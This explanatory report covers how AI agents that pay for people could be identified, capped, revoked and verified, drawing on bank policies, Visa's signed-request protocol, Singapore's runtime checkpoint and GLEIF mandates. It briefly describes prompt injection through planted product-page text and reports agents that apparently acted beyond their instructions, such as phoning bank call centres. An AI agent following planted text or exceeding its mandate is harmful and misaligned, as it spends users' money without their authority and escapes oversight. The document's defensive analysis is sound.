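# How AI agents that pay and commit for people should be identified, limited, revoked and verified

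## What a person hands over when software pays for them

An AI agent is software that takes actions for someone without asking for approval of each step. A chatbot can recommend a coffee machine, but an agent can also open the shop's website, fill the basket and pay. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with older software, where a click on a "buy" button clearly records what the customer wanted. An agent works from a loose instruction, perhaps a voice message or a forwarded email, and has to infer the rest.

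Payment companies have been building for such agents since 2025. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) dates live agent payments on the Visa and Mastercard networks to December 2025. GLEIF, a foundation that oversees a worldwide identifier for companies, thinks existing law can assign responsibility when an agent pays, but that there is no practical way to show who authorised what. GLEIF wants its own identifier to be part of the solution, but people with no product to sell describe the same gap.

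### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

For example, the owner of a household assistant might let it buy supplies unsupervised from three shops, spending at most $20 a purchase and $200 a month. The owner is the *user*, whom the law calls the principal. The company that runs the assistant is the *operator*.

The user types the instruction once, at the start of the month, and links a bank card. The operator stores both. On the ninth, the agent works out from past orders that the dishwasher tablets are nearly gone, compares the three shops, finds a box for $14 and submits the card details. The shop's payment company sends a request to the card network, such as Visa, which routes it to the user's bank. The bank checks that the card is valid, the money is there and nothing looks like fraud, and approves or declines the payment within seconds. If the bank approves it, the shop ships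 the box. Settlement, the movement of money from the user's bank to the shop's, usually follows a day or more later.

The user acted only at the start. The bank that released the money received a card number, an amount and a shop's name, but not the rule about $20 and $200, because that rule is kept in the operator's records. Unless somebody passes the rule on to the bank, only the operator's software holds the agent to the limit.

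The monthly limit is harder to enforce than the limit on each purchase. Any of the three shops could refuse an order for $21, but none sees what the agent spent at the other two. If each shop kept its own count up to $200, the agent could spend $600, so someone who can see the spending at all three has to add it up. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, gives a company version of the same rule, which allows single orders up to $2,000 but no more than $50,000 in a week. Madhira argues that existing access systems generally have no common way to express such a rule so that independent parties would all evaluate it the same way.

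### Keys, signatures, credentials and tokens

Most of the proposed remedies depend on digital signatures. A program generates a *key pair*, which is two long, mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the holder's device computes a *digital signature* from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can use it to check whether the signature fits that exact message. It is impossible in practice to work out the private key from the public one.

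In the household, the user's phone could sign a sentence that lets the agent spend up to $20 per purchase at three named shops until 31 December. A shop can check the signed sentence without calling the user, and the check fails if somebody changes 20 to 200. A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key on that message. It doesn't prove that the owner was holding the phone or read the sentence first.

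A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is, so the shop also needs a *credential*. Like a passport, a credential is an issuer's statement about the holder, and the issuer signs the digital version. For an agent, the statement might be that a certain public key belongs to a named operator's household assistant. Its reliability depends on how carefully the issuer checked. Birch (2026) warns in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk for Nordic merchants, that a credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority behind it starts with a shell company.

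An *access token* is a short piece of data that lets its holder use an account or service until it expires or someone cancels it. To give an agent access to a bank account, the user logs in at the bank and agrees to a list of permissions. The bank then gives the agent a token, which the agent presents with every request. The user enters the password only on the bank's login page. The most common kind of token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. It can confirm that a system may reach an account, but as Madhira points out, it carries little information about whether a particular action is appropriate.

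### Why a shared password fails

Without any of this, a person can simply give the agent the bank password. It works at once, which is its whole appeal.

The bank then can't tell the agent from its customer. South notes that systems today often log an agent's actions the same way as the user's own, so nobody can reconstruct who did what. If the customer later denies sending a payment, the bank has no record to check that claim against.

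The bank also can't hold the agent to $20, because it can't tell the agent from the customer. The agent can do anything the customer can, including adding payees, changing the postal address and emptying the savings account. To stop the agent, the customer has to change the password, which also locks out a spouse or a budgeting app that relied on it. The bank could freeze the account, but that would stop rent payments as well as the agent's purchases.

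South proposes replacing impersonation with *delegated authority*, in which the user gives the agent limited power to act under the agent's own identity. The token then carries separate identifiers for the user and the agent, so the bank can log both, cap the agent's spending separately, and cancel the agent's token without affecting the user's own login.

Shops face a version of the same problem when an agent types a card number into an ordinary checkout page. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that 80% of agent orders on the fraud-prevention company's network went through shops' own pages in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. On those pages the agent browses and fills in forms as a shopper would, so the shop may not know it is dealing with an agent unless the agent identifies itself in some other way.

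Two products from late 2026 at least partly separate the agent from the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet on 13 November that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items and the total and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The household assistant could not use this wallet yet, because the user has to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance later, within set limits.

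Walmart, the US retailer, comes closer to the household case. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reported its plan for "Agent Profiles" in October. According to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*, each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account, and the customer can set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, below which the agent buys without asking. The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported that Walmart also bars agents from card data and lets customers revoke an agent's access at any time. Meta's agent Muse has been able to buy there since 24 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. So Walmart can identify, cap and cut off an agent, while a bank can do none of these things if the customer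 has shared a password with the agent. But Walmart's limit applies only to purchases at Walmart. The household's other two shops would need their own limits, and even then nobody would be tracking the $200 total across all three.

### Three requirements

Proposals for making agent payments safe come down to three requirements.

*Permissioned counterparties.* A counterparty is the shop, bank or other agent that an agent deals with. It is permissioned if it enters a transaction only after someone has checked its identity and standing. Shops and banks want to know who runs the agent and for whom. The industry calls this check *Know Your Agent* (KYA), after the customer checks that banks already carry out. The agent also has to establish that a shop is a real business and that the bank account belongs to it, and Birch thinks merchants often overlook this second check. Many schemes rely on a *registry*,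 a list that links an agent or operator to a key, an accountable party and a current status.

*Revocable authority.* Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. If the user dismisses the household assistant on the twelfth, after it has spent $120, it should not be able to spend the remaining $80. Madhira adds that revocation must also end any authority the agent has passed to a second agent.

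*Verifiable software.* An *attestation* is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running and where. The shop or bank compares the attested software with the version it expects. An operator's good reputation doesn't establish which software is running, because the operator or an intruder may have recently changed it.

Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose the user cancels on the twelfth, the operator neglects to pass the cancellation on, and an intruder replaces the program on the operator's servers that evening. When an order for soap reaches one of the shops on the thirteenth, the registry entry still lists the right agent, operator and user, but the user has withdrawn permission and the program is not the one the user chose.

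Suppose instead that a thief has copied the agent's bearer token and uses it from a home-made script. Nobody has cancelled the authority, so it is still valid, with $80 left to spend, but the shop is dealing with an unknown program run by an unknown person. In another case, only the software is in order. Someone with no traceable identity runs an unmodified copy of the assistant on properly attested hardware, but presents a permission that expired in October.

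Checking the software as well as the permission helps, but it isn't enough, because the thief could run a genuine copy of the assistant and pass both checks.

Birch says a merchant must find out which agent placed an order, for whom, and whether that person actually told the agent to place it. None of the three requirements covers the last point. A known agent with current permission and the right software can still buy the wrong thing for $19, because it misread the instruction or because of *prompt injection*, text that someone planted in a product page to make the agent follow different instructions.

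### How far such agents are in use

Purchases that agents complete are growing fast from a very low base, but many of the large figures in the press measure something else. On Cyber Monday 2026, visitors who came to US shops from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, according to Adobe data in etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). Those visitors followed a link, and the data do not measure how often an AI handled the whole purchase. The analytics firm Quantum Metric found that visitors from AI services bought less often than average in the days before Cyber Monday, at 3.01% against 3.82%.

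Forter counts only orders that an agent itself placed. Between 26 and 30 November 2026 it recorded 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. Forter does not give the number of orders behind that multiple, and it sells protection to the shops concerned. The average agent order was $218, more than ten times the household's limit. Over the previous 90 days, 26% of agent orders were under $50.

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion in US online sales from start to finish in 2026. That would be less than a tenth of the $15.6 billion that shoppers spent online on Cyber Monday alone, according to Revell's *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (2026). But at least one of the forecast's units must be wrong, because the series grows by about 11% a year yet reaches $2.17 trillion in 2030. If the early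 figures should also be in trillions, they look more like all US online retail than the agents' part of it.

AI agents are becoming available before most consumers trust them to buy things unsupervised. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026), and Meta counted more than 10 million Muse users six weeks after launch (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). But when the US identity company Okta asked consumers whether they would let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, as the household assistant does, 31% said they were likely to and 67% unlikely, Digiday reports.

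The companies and engineers involved disagree about which safeguards should come first. The most cautious banks want a person to release each payment, and by October 2026 several large US banks were blocking unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money, according to Cross (2026), *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*. Card networks would admit agents that they have registered and certified. Meta and other agent makers want customers to be free to choose any agent. Protocol designers, including Google's, rely on the *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, within stated limits. Developers who work with open ledgers, which are shared databases that no single company runs, let any agent register. Attestation engineers want hardware proof of which program is running before anyone relies on what it presents.

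## Banks that want a person to release each payment

Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account. International Business Times' *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reported in October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers towards that rule. Several other US banks are stricter for now. They let outside agents read balances through bank-approved connections but not make payments from inside an account.

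These restrictions apply to agents that log in to a bank account. The household assistant could still pay a shop by card, because the payment request reaches the bank through the card network. Moynihan's rule, taken literally, would cover card purchases too.

### Why a person should look first

A wrong payment is usually harder to fix than a misread balance. Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that a wire transfer has no undo button. If an agent misreads a bill and wires $1,400 instead of $140, the recipient may have moved the money before the user notices.

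The risk is greater because many customers may use the same agent, so one fault or one piece of planted text could set off wrong payments from many accounts on the same day. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, warned analysts on 13 October that there could be "thousands" of rogue agents (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). A legal update in the National Law Review (2026) describes more specific risks, including bots that pose as legitimate agents and agents that change who receives a payment. It also notes that sharing a login defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check (often a code on a phone) meant to show that the customer is present.

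A person who sees the payee and the amount can catch some of these errors without knowing anything about the agent. The bank doesn't have to establish who built it, whether its operator is honest or which program is running. The best argument for human approval is that it can work even when all the other checks have failed, provided that the agent can't also operate the phone on which the customer approves the payment.

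There is little evidence of actual harm so far. The news site Axios reported on 22 October that some agents had phoned bank call centres or seemed to act beyond their instructions, but no confirmed report showed a customer losing money as a result, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Attempts are also rare at Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion in client assets. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week, which he took to mean that people aren't ready to trust AI with their accounts (Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*). The banks are therefore acting on harm they expect, which is reasonable when payments are hard to reverse, but nobody can yet say how much loss the restrictions prevent.

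### What six firms did in October and November 2026

Press accounts differ on how many firms block outside AI agents from moving money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) names JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab. The National Law Review also reports four, but it lists only three and describes Wells Fargo as an exception. The firms' own statements and terms are more mixed than these accounts suggest.

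JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that use a customer's login. A spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank does not permit this "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said only that the bank blocks such services when it can, according to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026). The bank's website *Terms of use* do allow an agent on its systems if the agent identifies itself, labels its traffic and answers truthfully when asked whether it is human, though the bank may shut it out at any time. JPMorgan also changed its separate digital banking agreement to prohibit third parties from using customers' logins, effective 27 October, according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. The National Law Review gives a date of 1 January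 2027 for an updated version that makes customers responsible for an agent's instructions.

Citi said in October that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or transact on its platforms. In November it changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in, as Wurster told analysts on 14 October. It is building a connection that would let outside AI models read information but not move money.

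Bank of America said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Later that month it asked customers not to give passwords to anyone, including an AI tool "that offers to act on your behalf" (TechRadar, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). The quoted wording is a warning, though some reports group it with the other banks' changes of terms.

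Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents from its platforms, according to an unnamed source in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. The bank had not come across any rogue agents there.

*Wells Fargo* has not announced a general block on agents, although Mint lists it among the banks restricting them. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes terms, in force since 24 November, that let the bank treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and block particular tools.

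### Reading a balance without a login

A user may want the household assistant to check the bank balance before it shops. Older budgeting apps often got the balance by logging in as the customer, with the customer's password, and copying figures off the page, a practice known as screen scraping.

A read-only connection uses an access token instead of the password. The user chooses which accounts to share, and the bank often issues the token to a company such as Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. The token works only on a separate interface built for software, and the bank checks every request against the token's permissions. The bank will return the balance but refuse to add a payee, even if planted text has tricked the agent into sending that request.

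So the bank enforces the limit regardless of how the agent behaves. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the restriction comes from the permissions Schwab sets. With different permissions, the same protocol could let an agent pay.

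Read-only access still has risks, because an agent that can see every transaction can leak them. It is safer partly because it leaves out services that some customers want, and it gives the bank control over what customers can hand to software. For example, in 2019 a US startup called Cushion was logging in to customers' accounts to dispute bank fees for them, and had won almost $1 million in refunds. A large bank threatened to block it and urged it to use an approved intermediary instead. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reported that Cushion's founder feared the approved route would not let the company contest fees.

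### What one approval covers

Under the European Union's technical standards for customer authentication (Delegated Regulation 2018/389), a bank generally has to check an online payment with two independent kinds of proof. These can be something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something the customer has (such as a phone) or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The check must also produce a code that works for only one amount and one payee, which ties the customer's approval to that single payment. The industry calls this *dynamic linking*.

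In a typical design, the agent prepares a €14 payment to a shop and submits it to the bank. The bank sends the amount and the payee's name to the customer's phone, where the customer reads them and confirms with a fingerprint. The phone then computes a code from those details and a secret key stored on the device. Before releasing the money, the bank checks that the code matches the payment. If someone has changed €14 to €140 or substituted another payee, the code no longer matches and the bank must refuse the payment.

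The customer approves only the payment of €14 to that shop, so the code would be just as valid if the agent had put the wrong tablets in the basket.

Even this rule doesn't require a person for every payment. A bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five of them in a row or spent €100 in total since the last check. It may also skip it for payees on a list of trusted recipients that the customer has confirmed, and for later payments in a fixed series of equal amounts to the same payee. Most of the household assistant's purchases could therefore go through in Europe without a person approving them. European lawmakers accepted small losses from unchecked payments in return for convenience, much as the household's owner did with the $20 limit.

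### Approving without reading

An approval protects the customer only if the customer reads it. Research on other kinds of prompt suggests that many people won't.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about its meaning.

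In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings during real browsing. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. Chrome users also dismissed the most common certificate error faster and more often than rarer ones, which is consistent with repetition reducing attention. But users of both browsers heeded most warnings about malicious sites. The gap between the browsers suggests that a warning's design affects whether people heed it, although the browsers' users may also differ.

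The closest evidence on AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks before it takes many actions. New users turned off these requests in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. Many had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

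None of these studies measured payments. A request that shows a sum of money may hold attention better than a list of technical permissions. The number of requests also matters a lot. If the household assistant's purchases average $14, its $200 monthly budget allows about 14 of them, or one approval every other day. Most people could probably keep reading requests at that rate. A company agent with the limits in Madhira's example, $2,000 an order and $50,000 a week, would need at least 25 approvals to spend its weekly budget, and hundreds if the orders were small.

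Banks could send fewer approval requests by asking only about large payments or new payees. That is likely to be better than asking about every payment, but banks would have to give up the rule that a person releases each one and decide which payments an agent may make alone.

### What is left to delegate

The household's owner wanted to receive dishwasher tablets without having to think about them. An assistant that asks before each payment still saves the owner the work of comparing shops and filling in forms, but the owner has to be available to answer. They could miss a scarce item that comes back into stock at three in the morning. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, objects that consumers approve goals, not every click, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*.

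The technology investor David Sacks wants banks to support agents that customers direct. He cites American Express, whose customers can connect an account to Meta's agent Muse and then limit or revoke its access (The Blaze, *Banks warn customers*, 2026). He accepts read-only access as an interim step and would approach full payment access carefully, which puts him closer to the banks than the public argument suggests. Theo Wasserberg of the finance software company Embat makes a similar case from corporate banking, where businesses have long let employees act on their accounts within set limits, with a second approval where needed and a record of who authorised what (ABC Money, *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*, 2026).

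Banks reply that they know which of a company's employees is acting and what that employee may do, but they don't know this about an agent using a customer's password. That is a good reason to refuse agents' password logins today, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve every payment once a bank can identify an agent and enforce a limit itself.

JPMorgan doesn't seem to object to software moving money. It is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Unlike outside agents, Smart Cash is a tool the bank controls and can take responsibility for, though this also gives the bank a commercial advantage.

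### Cheap deposits

Banks earn money from customers who leave cash in accounts that pay almost nothing. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that AI assistants could automatically move this cash to wherever it earns most. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. On $5,000, a customer would earn $165 to $250 a year instead of $5.

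Albu reports an estimate of what this could cost. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year (the rounded figures give $48 billion), close to half their combined annual earnings. The estimate shows how much is at stake, but it isn't a forecast, because it assumes that every dollar starts to earn 3%, including money that customers need for next week's bills, and doesn't estimate how many people would use such an agent.

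Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear of an exodus of deposits "completely overdone", because customers can already move their money online quickly. But most of them haven't, and with an agent they wouldn't need to remember to move it. Lohrfink, who is outside the banks, likewise says the effort of switching keeps cash where banks can lend it out at higher rates.

JPMorgan has also charged for access before. It raised security concerns in its 2025 dispute with Plaid over customer data too, and that dispute ended with an agreement under which Plaid pays, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. The bank may profit from the block, but its concerns about shared passwords can still be valid.

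The commercial motive explains a complete block on outside payments much better than it explains Moynihan's rule. With read-only access, an agent can already find idle cash and point out a better rate. If the bank also let the agent prepare the transfer, the customer could move the whole $5,000 with one tap. Requiring a person's approval would slow an agent that moves money every day but would do little to keep cheap deposits at the bank.

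## Card networks that admit registered and certified agents

Visa and Mastercard earn fees when people pay by card, so they gain from agents that complete purchases. Banks, however, may lose low-interest deposits if agents move customers' money elsewhere. Both networks would let an agent buy without a person approving each payment, as long as an identifiable party is accountable for the agent.

A shop in Lisbon accepts a tourist's card because a bank stands behind it under the network's rules, so the shop doesn't have to judge the tourist's character. Similarly, if a shop knows which company runs an agent, it can complain to that company, and the network can expel the company. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides Know Your Agent into five checks: who operates the agent, which legal person ultimately stands behind it, what it is able to do, what it is allowed to do, and who can pause it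 or put right what it did.

Forestell (2025), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, argues in *From bot to buyer* that shops also lose customers when they turn all agents away. Shops have tuned their fraud systems to catch behaviour that doesn't look human, so those systems often block honest agents. But Visa also saw transactions started by malicious bots rise 25% over six months, and 40% in the US. A shop that can't tell honest agents from malicious bots has to either lose customers or let in thieves. The figures cover malicious bots in general and don't show how many posed as shopping agents.

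GLEIF, the foundation for company identifiers, argues that permission given in advance can keep a responsible human in the chain even if nobody is present when the agent pays, although courts in some countries may disagree. This is its response to bankers who want a person to release every payment. For the household assistant, the human decision would be the owner's instruction at the start of the month. The argument is reasonable for a $14 box of tablets. It is weaker for a large wire transfer, because the customer may never get the money back, even if they can sue an accountable operator afterwards.

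### How a shop recognises a registered agent

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It worked with Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) explains how Cloudflare checks an agent's requests. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same signing method as Visa's protocol.

The operator first registers its agent with Visa. The operator keeps the agent's private key, and Visa hosts the public key in a directory where shops and companies such as Cloudflare can fetch it. Mastercard hosts a separate directory for the agents it has registered.

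On the ninth of the month, the household assistant opens a shop's page for dishwasher tablets. It sends an ordinary web request with two extra lines. One lists what the agent has signed, and the other holds the signature. Lohe and Allen print a sample with these signed fields:

| Signed field | Value in the sample | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Site | www.example.com | Ties the signature to one shop |
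| Page | /path/to/resource | Ties it to one page |
| Created | Midnight UTC, 1 January 2025 | Start of validity |
| Expires | One hour later | End of validity |
| Key identifier | A string of 43 characters | Tells the shop which public key to use |
| Algorithm | Ed25519 | Names the signature method |
| Nonce | A long random string | Exposes a reused request |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Should show whether the agent is browsing or paying |

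The shop can leave the checking to Cloudflare, which receives the request before the shop does. Cloudflare checks that both extra lines are present and reads the key identifier. It uses its stored copy of that public key if it has one, and otherwise fetches the key from the directory. It then confirms that the current time falls between the creation and expiry times.

The nonce is a value that the agent uses only once. Suppose a thief records the assistant's request and sends it again ten minutes later. The request hasn't expired and the signature is genuine, but Cloudflare has recently seen that nonce, so it refuses the request. If the thief substitutes a new nonce, the signature no longer matches. Cloudflare only has to store each nonce until the request expires, because after that it rejects any copy as expired.

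Next, Cloudflare checks the tag. The protocol defines one tag value for browsing and another for paying, so a shop can let agents read its catalogue but refuse their orders. The printed sample has a more general tag, which would fail this check. Finally, Cloudflare rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature with the public key.

Shops have to do little to support this, which matters to Visa because more than 175 million merchant locations accept its cards. In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker described the protocol as needing no code, though shops may have to connect to Visa's developer service to use the verification system. Cloudflare also planned a single setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. A shop that turned it on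 would depend heavily on how carefully the networks choose whom to register.

### What the signature leaves out

The sample signature doesn't cover the body of the request, where an order form usually puts the quantity and delivery address, or anything after a question mark in the web address. The signing standard lets an agent sign these parts too, but a shop can rely only on the parts the agent has signed.

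Visa's protocol signs customer details and payment details separately, according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, written by outside developers. Someone could replace anything added outside those signatures without the shop noticing.

All these signatures come from the same private key, which the agent's side holds, not the user's phone. A signature shows only that somebody with that key vouches for the user's permission, although Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) presents it as a way for a shop to verify the permission itself. The shop can hold the operator to its word, but if the operator's software has lost track of the $20 limit, it would sign a $190 order just as it would a $14 one. Other designs, including Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, try to address this with a signed record of what the user wanted.

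An agent's signature, like any digital signature, doesn't show which program produced it or whether planted text misled the agent. If an intruder copies the private key, the intruder's requests will pass every check until somebody removes or replaces the matching public key.

The key also doesn't necessarily identify one household's assistant. The networks register agents as products, so thousands of customers' assistants could sign with the same key. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information such as safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought IDs most worthwhile where a system could have large effects, such as in financial transactions. With these IDs, a shop could report one household's faulty assistant without casting doubt on everyone else's,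 but somebody would have to issue and maintain far more IDs.

### One check for several networks

An operator that wants its agent to work with Visa, Mastercard and a digital wallet currently has to meet each one's requirements separately. On 10 September 2026, Ant International (2026), the payments company behind the Alipay+ wallet network, announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a three-part plan for a shared Know Your Agent framework.

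Under the announcement, each agent would be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or business, but not necessarily to more than one of them. If the household assistant buys the wrong thing, the shop may need to know both who runs the software and who sent it.

Shared certification would require each agent to meet common security and behaviour requirements. A certificate can go out of date within a week of the test if the operator changes the agent's underlying model or gives it new tools. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore treats ongoing monitoring as part of knowing an agent.

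The networks would continuously reassess agents by combining identity data with signals from transactions. A card network is well placed to do this because it can see that an agent has begun ordering gift cards at hundreds of shops, while each shop sees only one order.

Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, notes that the companies' announcement had no technical specifications, governance arrangements or timetable. The companies also didn't explain what an agent must do to pass certification, who would test it or what would happen if two networks disagreed. Each network would keep its own approval and risk processes, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*. So Mastercard could still reject an agent that Visa accepts, and the standard may mostly save operators paperwork.

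Ant International has its own KYA framework, with a proprietary trust rating that determines how much autonomy an agent gets, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. A shared framework would have to settle whether other networks can see or challenge such a rating. EMVCo, the technical standards body owned by the big card networks, might eventually publish common rules. It released a draft framework for agent payments for public review until 30 September, but left KYA for possible later publications.

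### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

A registered agent may still go wrong on any later purchase. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with banks and payment companies on a check that runs on each purchase. They published it on 3 July 2026 as Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

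Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components, which might work as follows if the household's bank adopted them. The assistant proposes a $14 payment, with a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The bank first matches the agent to its entry in a registry. It then retrieves the rules that apply, which can come from the law, the bank's own policies or the user's instructions. A "disposition engine" compares the payment with those rules and either allows it, refuses it, sends it to a person, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. The last component is a log that the bank can add entries to, and any later change to those entries would be detectable.

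This would solve the monthly limit problem in some cases, because a bank that handles all the payments can add them up and stop at $200. The bank has to be able to separate the agent's spending from the owner's, and the total will be wrong if the agent also pays from another account.

SAFR also fits the most cautious banks' position. A bank could start by sending every payment to a person for approval, then let small payments to familiar shops go through automatically once it had some experience of the agent. It wouldn't need a different system for each policy.

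Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to install the checkpoint. In one, the agent produces the record before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts an existing agent's requests. The gateway seems safer against a misbehaving agent, because the agent can't skip the check unless it can pay another way. Even with a gateway, the agent's reason for a payment may be mistaken, so a bank should give more weight to facts it can check, such as the amount and the payee.

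According to Tan (2026), in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, Visa, Mastercard, Ant International, the insurer Manulife and others contributed use cases to the paper, and MAS has since released open-source software that implements the framework. Agents that customers bring from outside are harder to handle because the bank may know nothing about them. On 19 November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced work on a "know your agent" protocol for such agents. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, a bank would learn from the protocol who the agent is and whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. The bank would then set its own terms and open a separate secure channel for the agent.

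Chia also advised customers not to give agents their passwords, as the American banks did, but MAS, unlike those banks, is planning a way to admit outside agents. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that MAS will also set up a sandbox, a supervised trial, for agents that manage company cash or make payments with digital money.

### A company, an officer and an agent

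When an agent acts for a company, a supplier or bank also needs to know whether the person who authorised it had the right to do so. GLEIF's scheme starts from the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies an organisation in a public database. The digital version, the verifiable LEI, lets the organisation prove cryptographically that the code is its own. Another credential can tie a named person to an official role there, such as chief financial officer.

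GLEIF proposes adding an *Agent Mandate Credential* at the end of this chain. In its example, a chief financial officer issues one to an agent that moves company cash between currencies. The credential sets the type of transaction, a maximum amount and an end date, and can restrict whom the agent may deal with. The agent attaches the whole chain to each payment instruction. The payment company checks that the company exists, that the officer holds the role, that the officer issued this mandate and hasn't withdrawn it, and that the payment falls within the mandate's limits.

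GLEIF's chain would show who authorised an agent much more clearly than the card networks' directories do. It would lead a bank to a specific officer of a specific company, whereas Visa's directory leads a shop to a registered agent. GLEIF argues that this may be more practical than defining the agent's own identity, since agents consist of many pieces of software that keep changing.

The last link is not yet a working standard. GLEIF still has to define the credential's exact format and decide whether an agent could pass its mandate to a second agent or whether the officer would have to issue another one. Payment companies also have no common interface for checking the chain. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, found that no technical standard covers the whole life of a delegation.

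A signed credential also can't keep the running total that a weekly or monthly limit requires. GLEIF considers whether the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider, a start-up or the company itself could keep this total, and notes that each has commercial reasons to want that role.

For the household, the scheme would help only partly. The operator could have an LEI, but the owner, as a private consumer, couldn't.

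### Estonia and China

A state that already issues identities to its citizens can fill that gap. Estonia's residents use a national electronic identity to log in to services and sign documents. On 17 June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes", which would let an agent act for a person or company with limited powers. An owner might, for example, limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a financial limit (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026).

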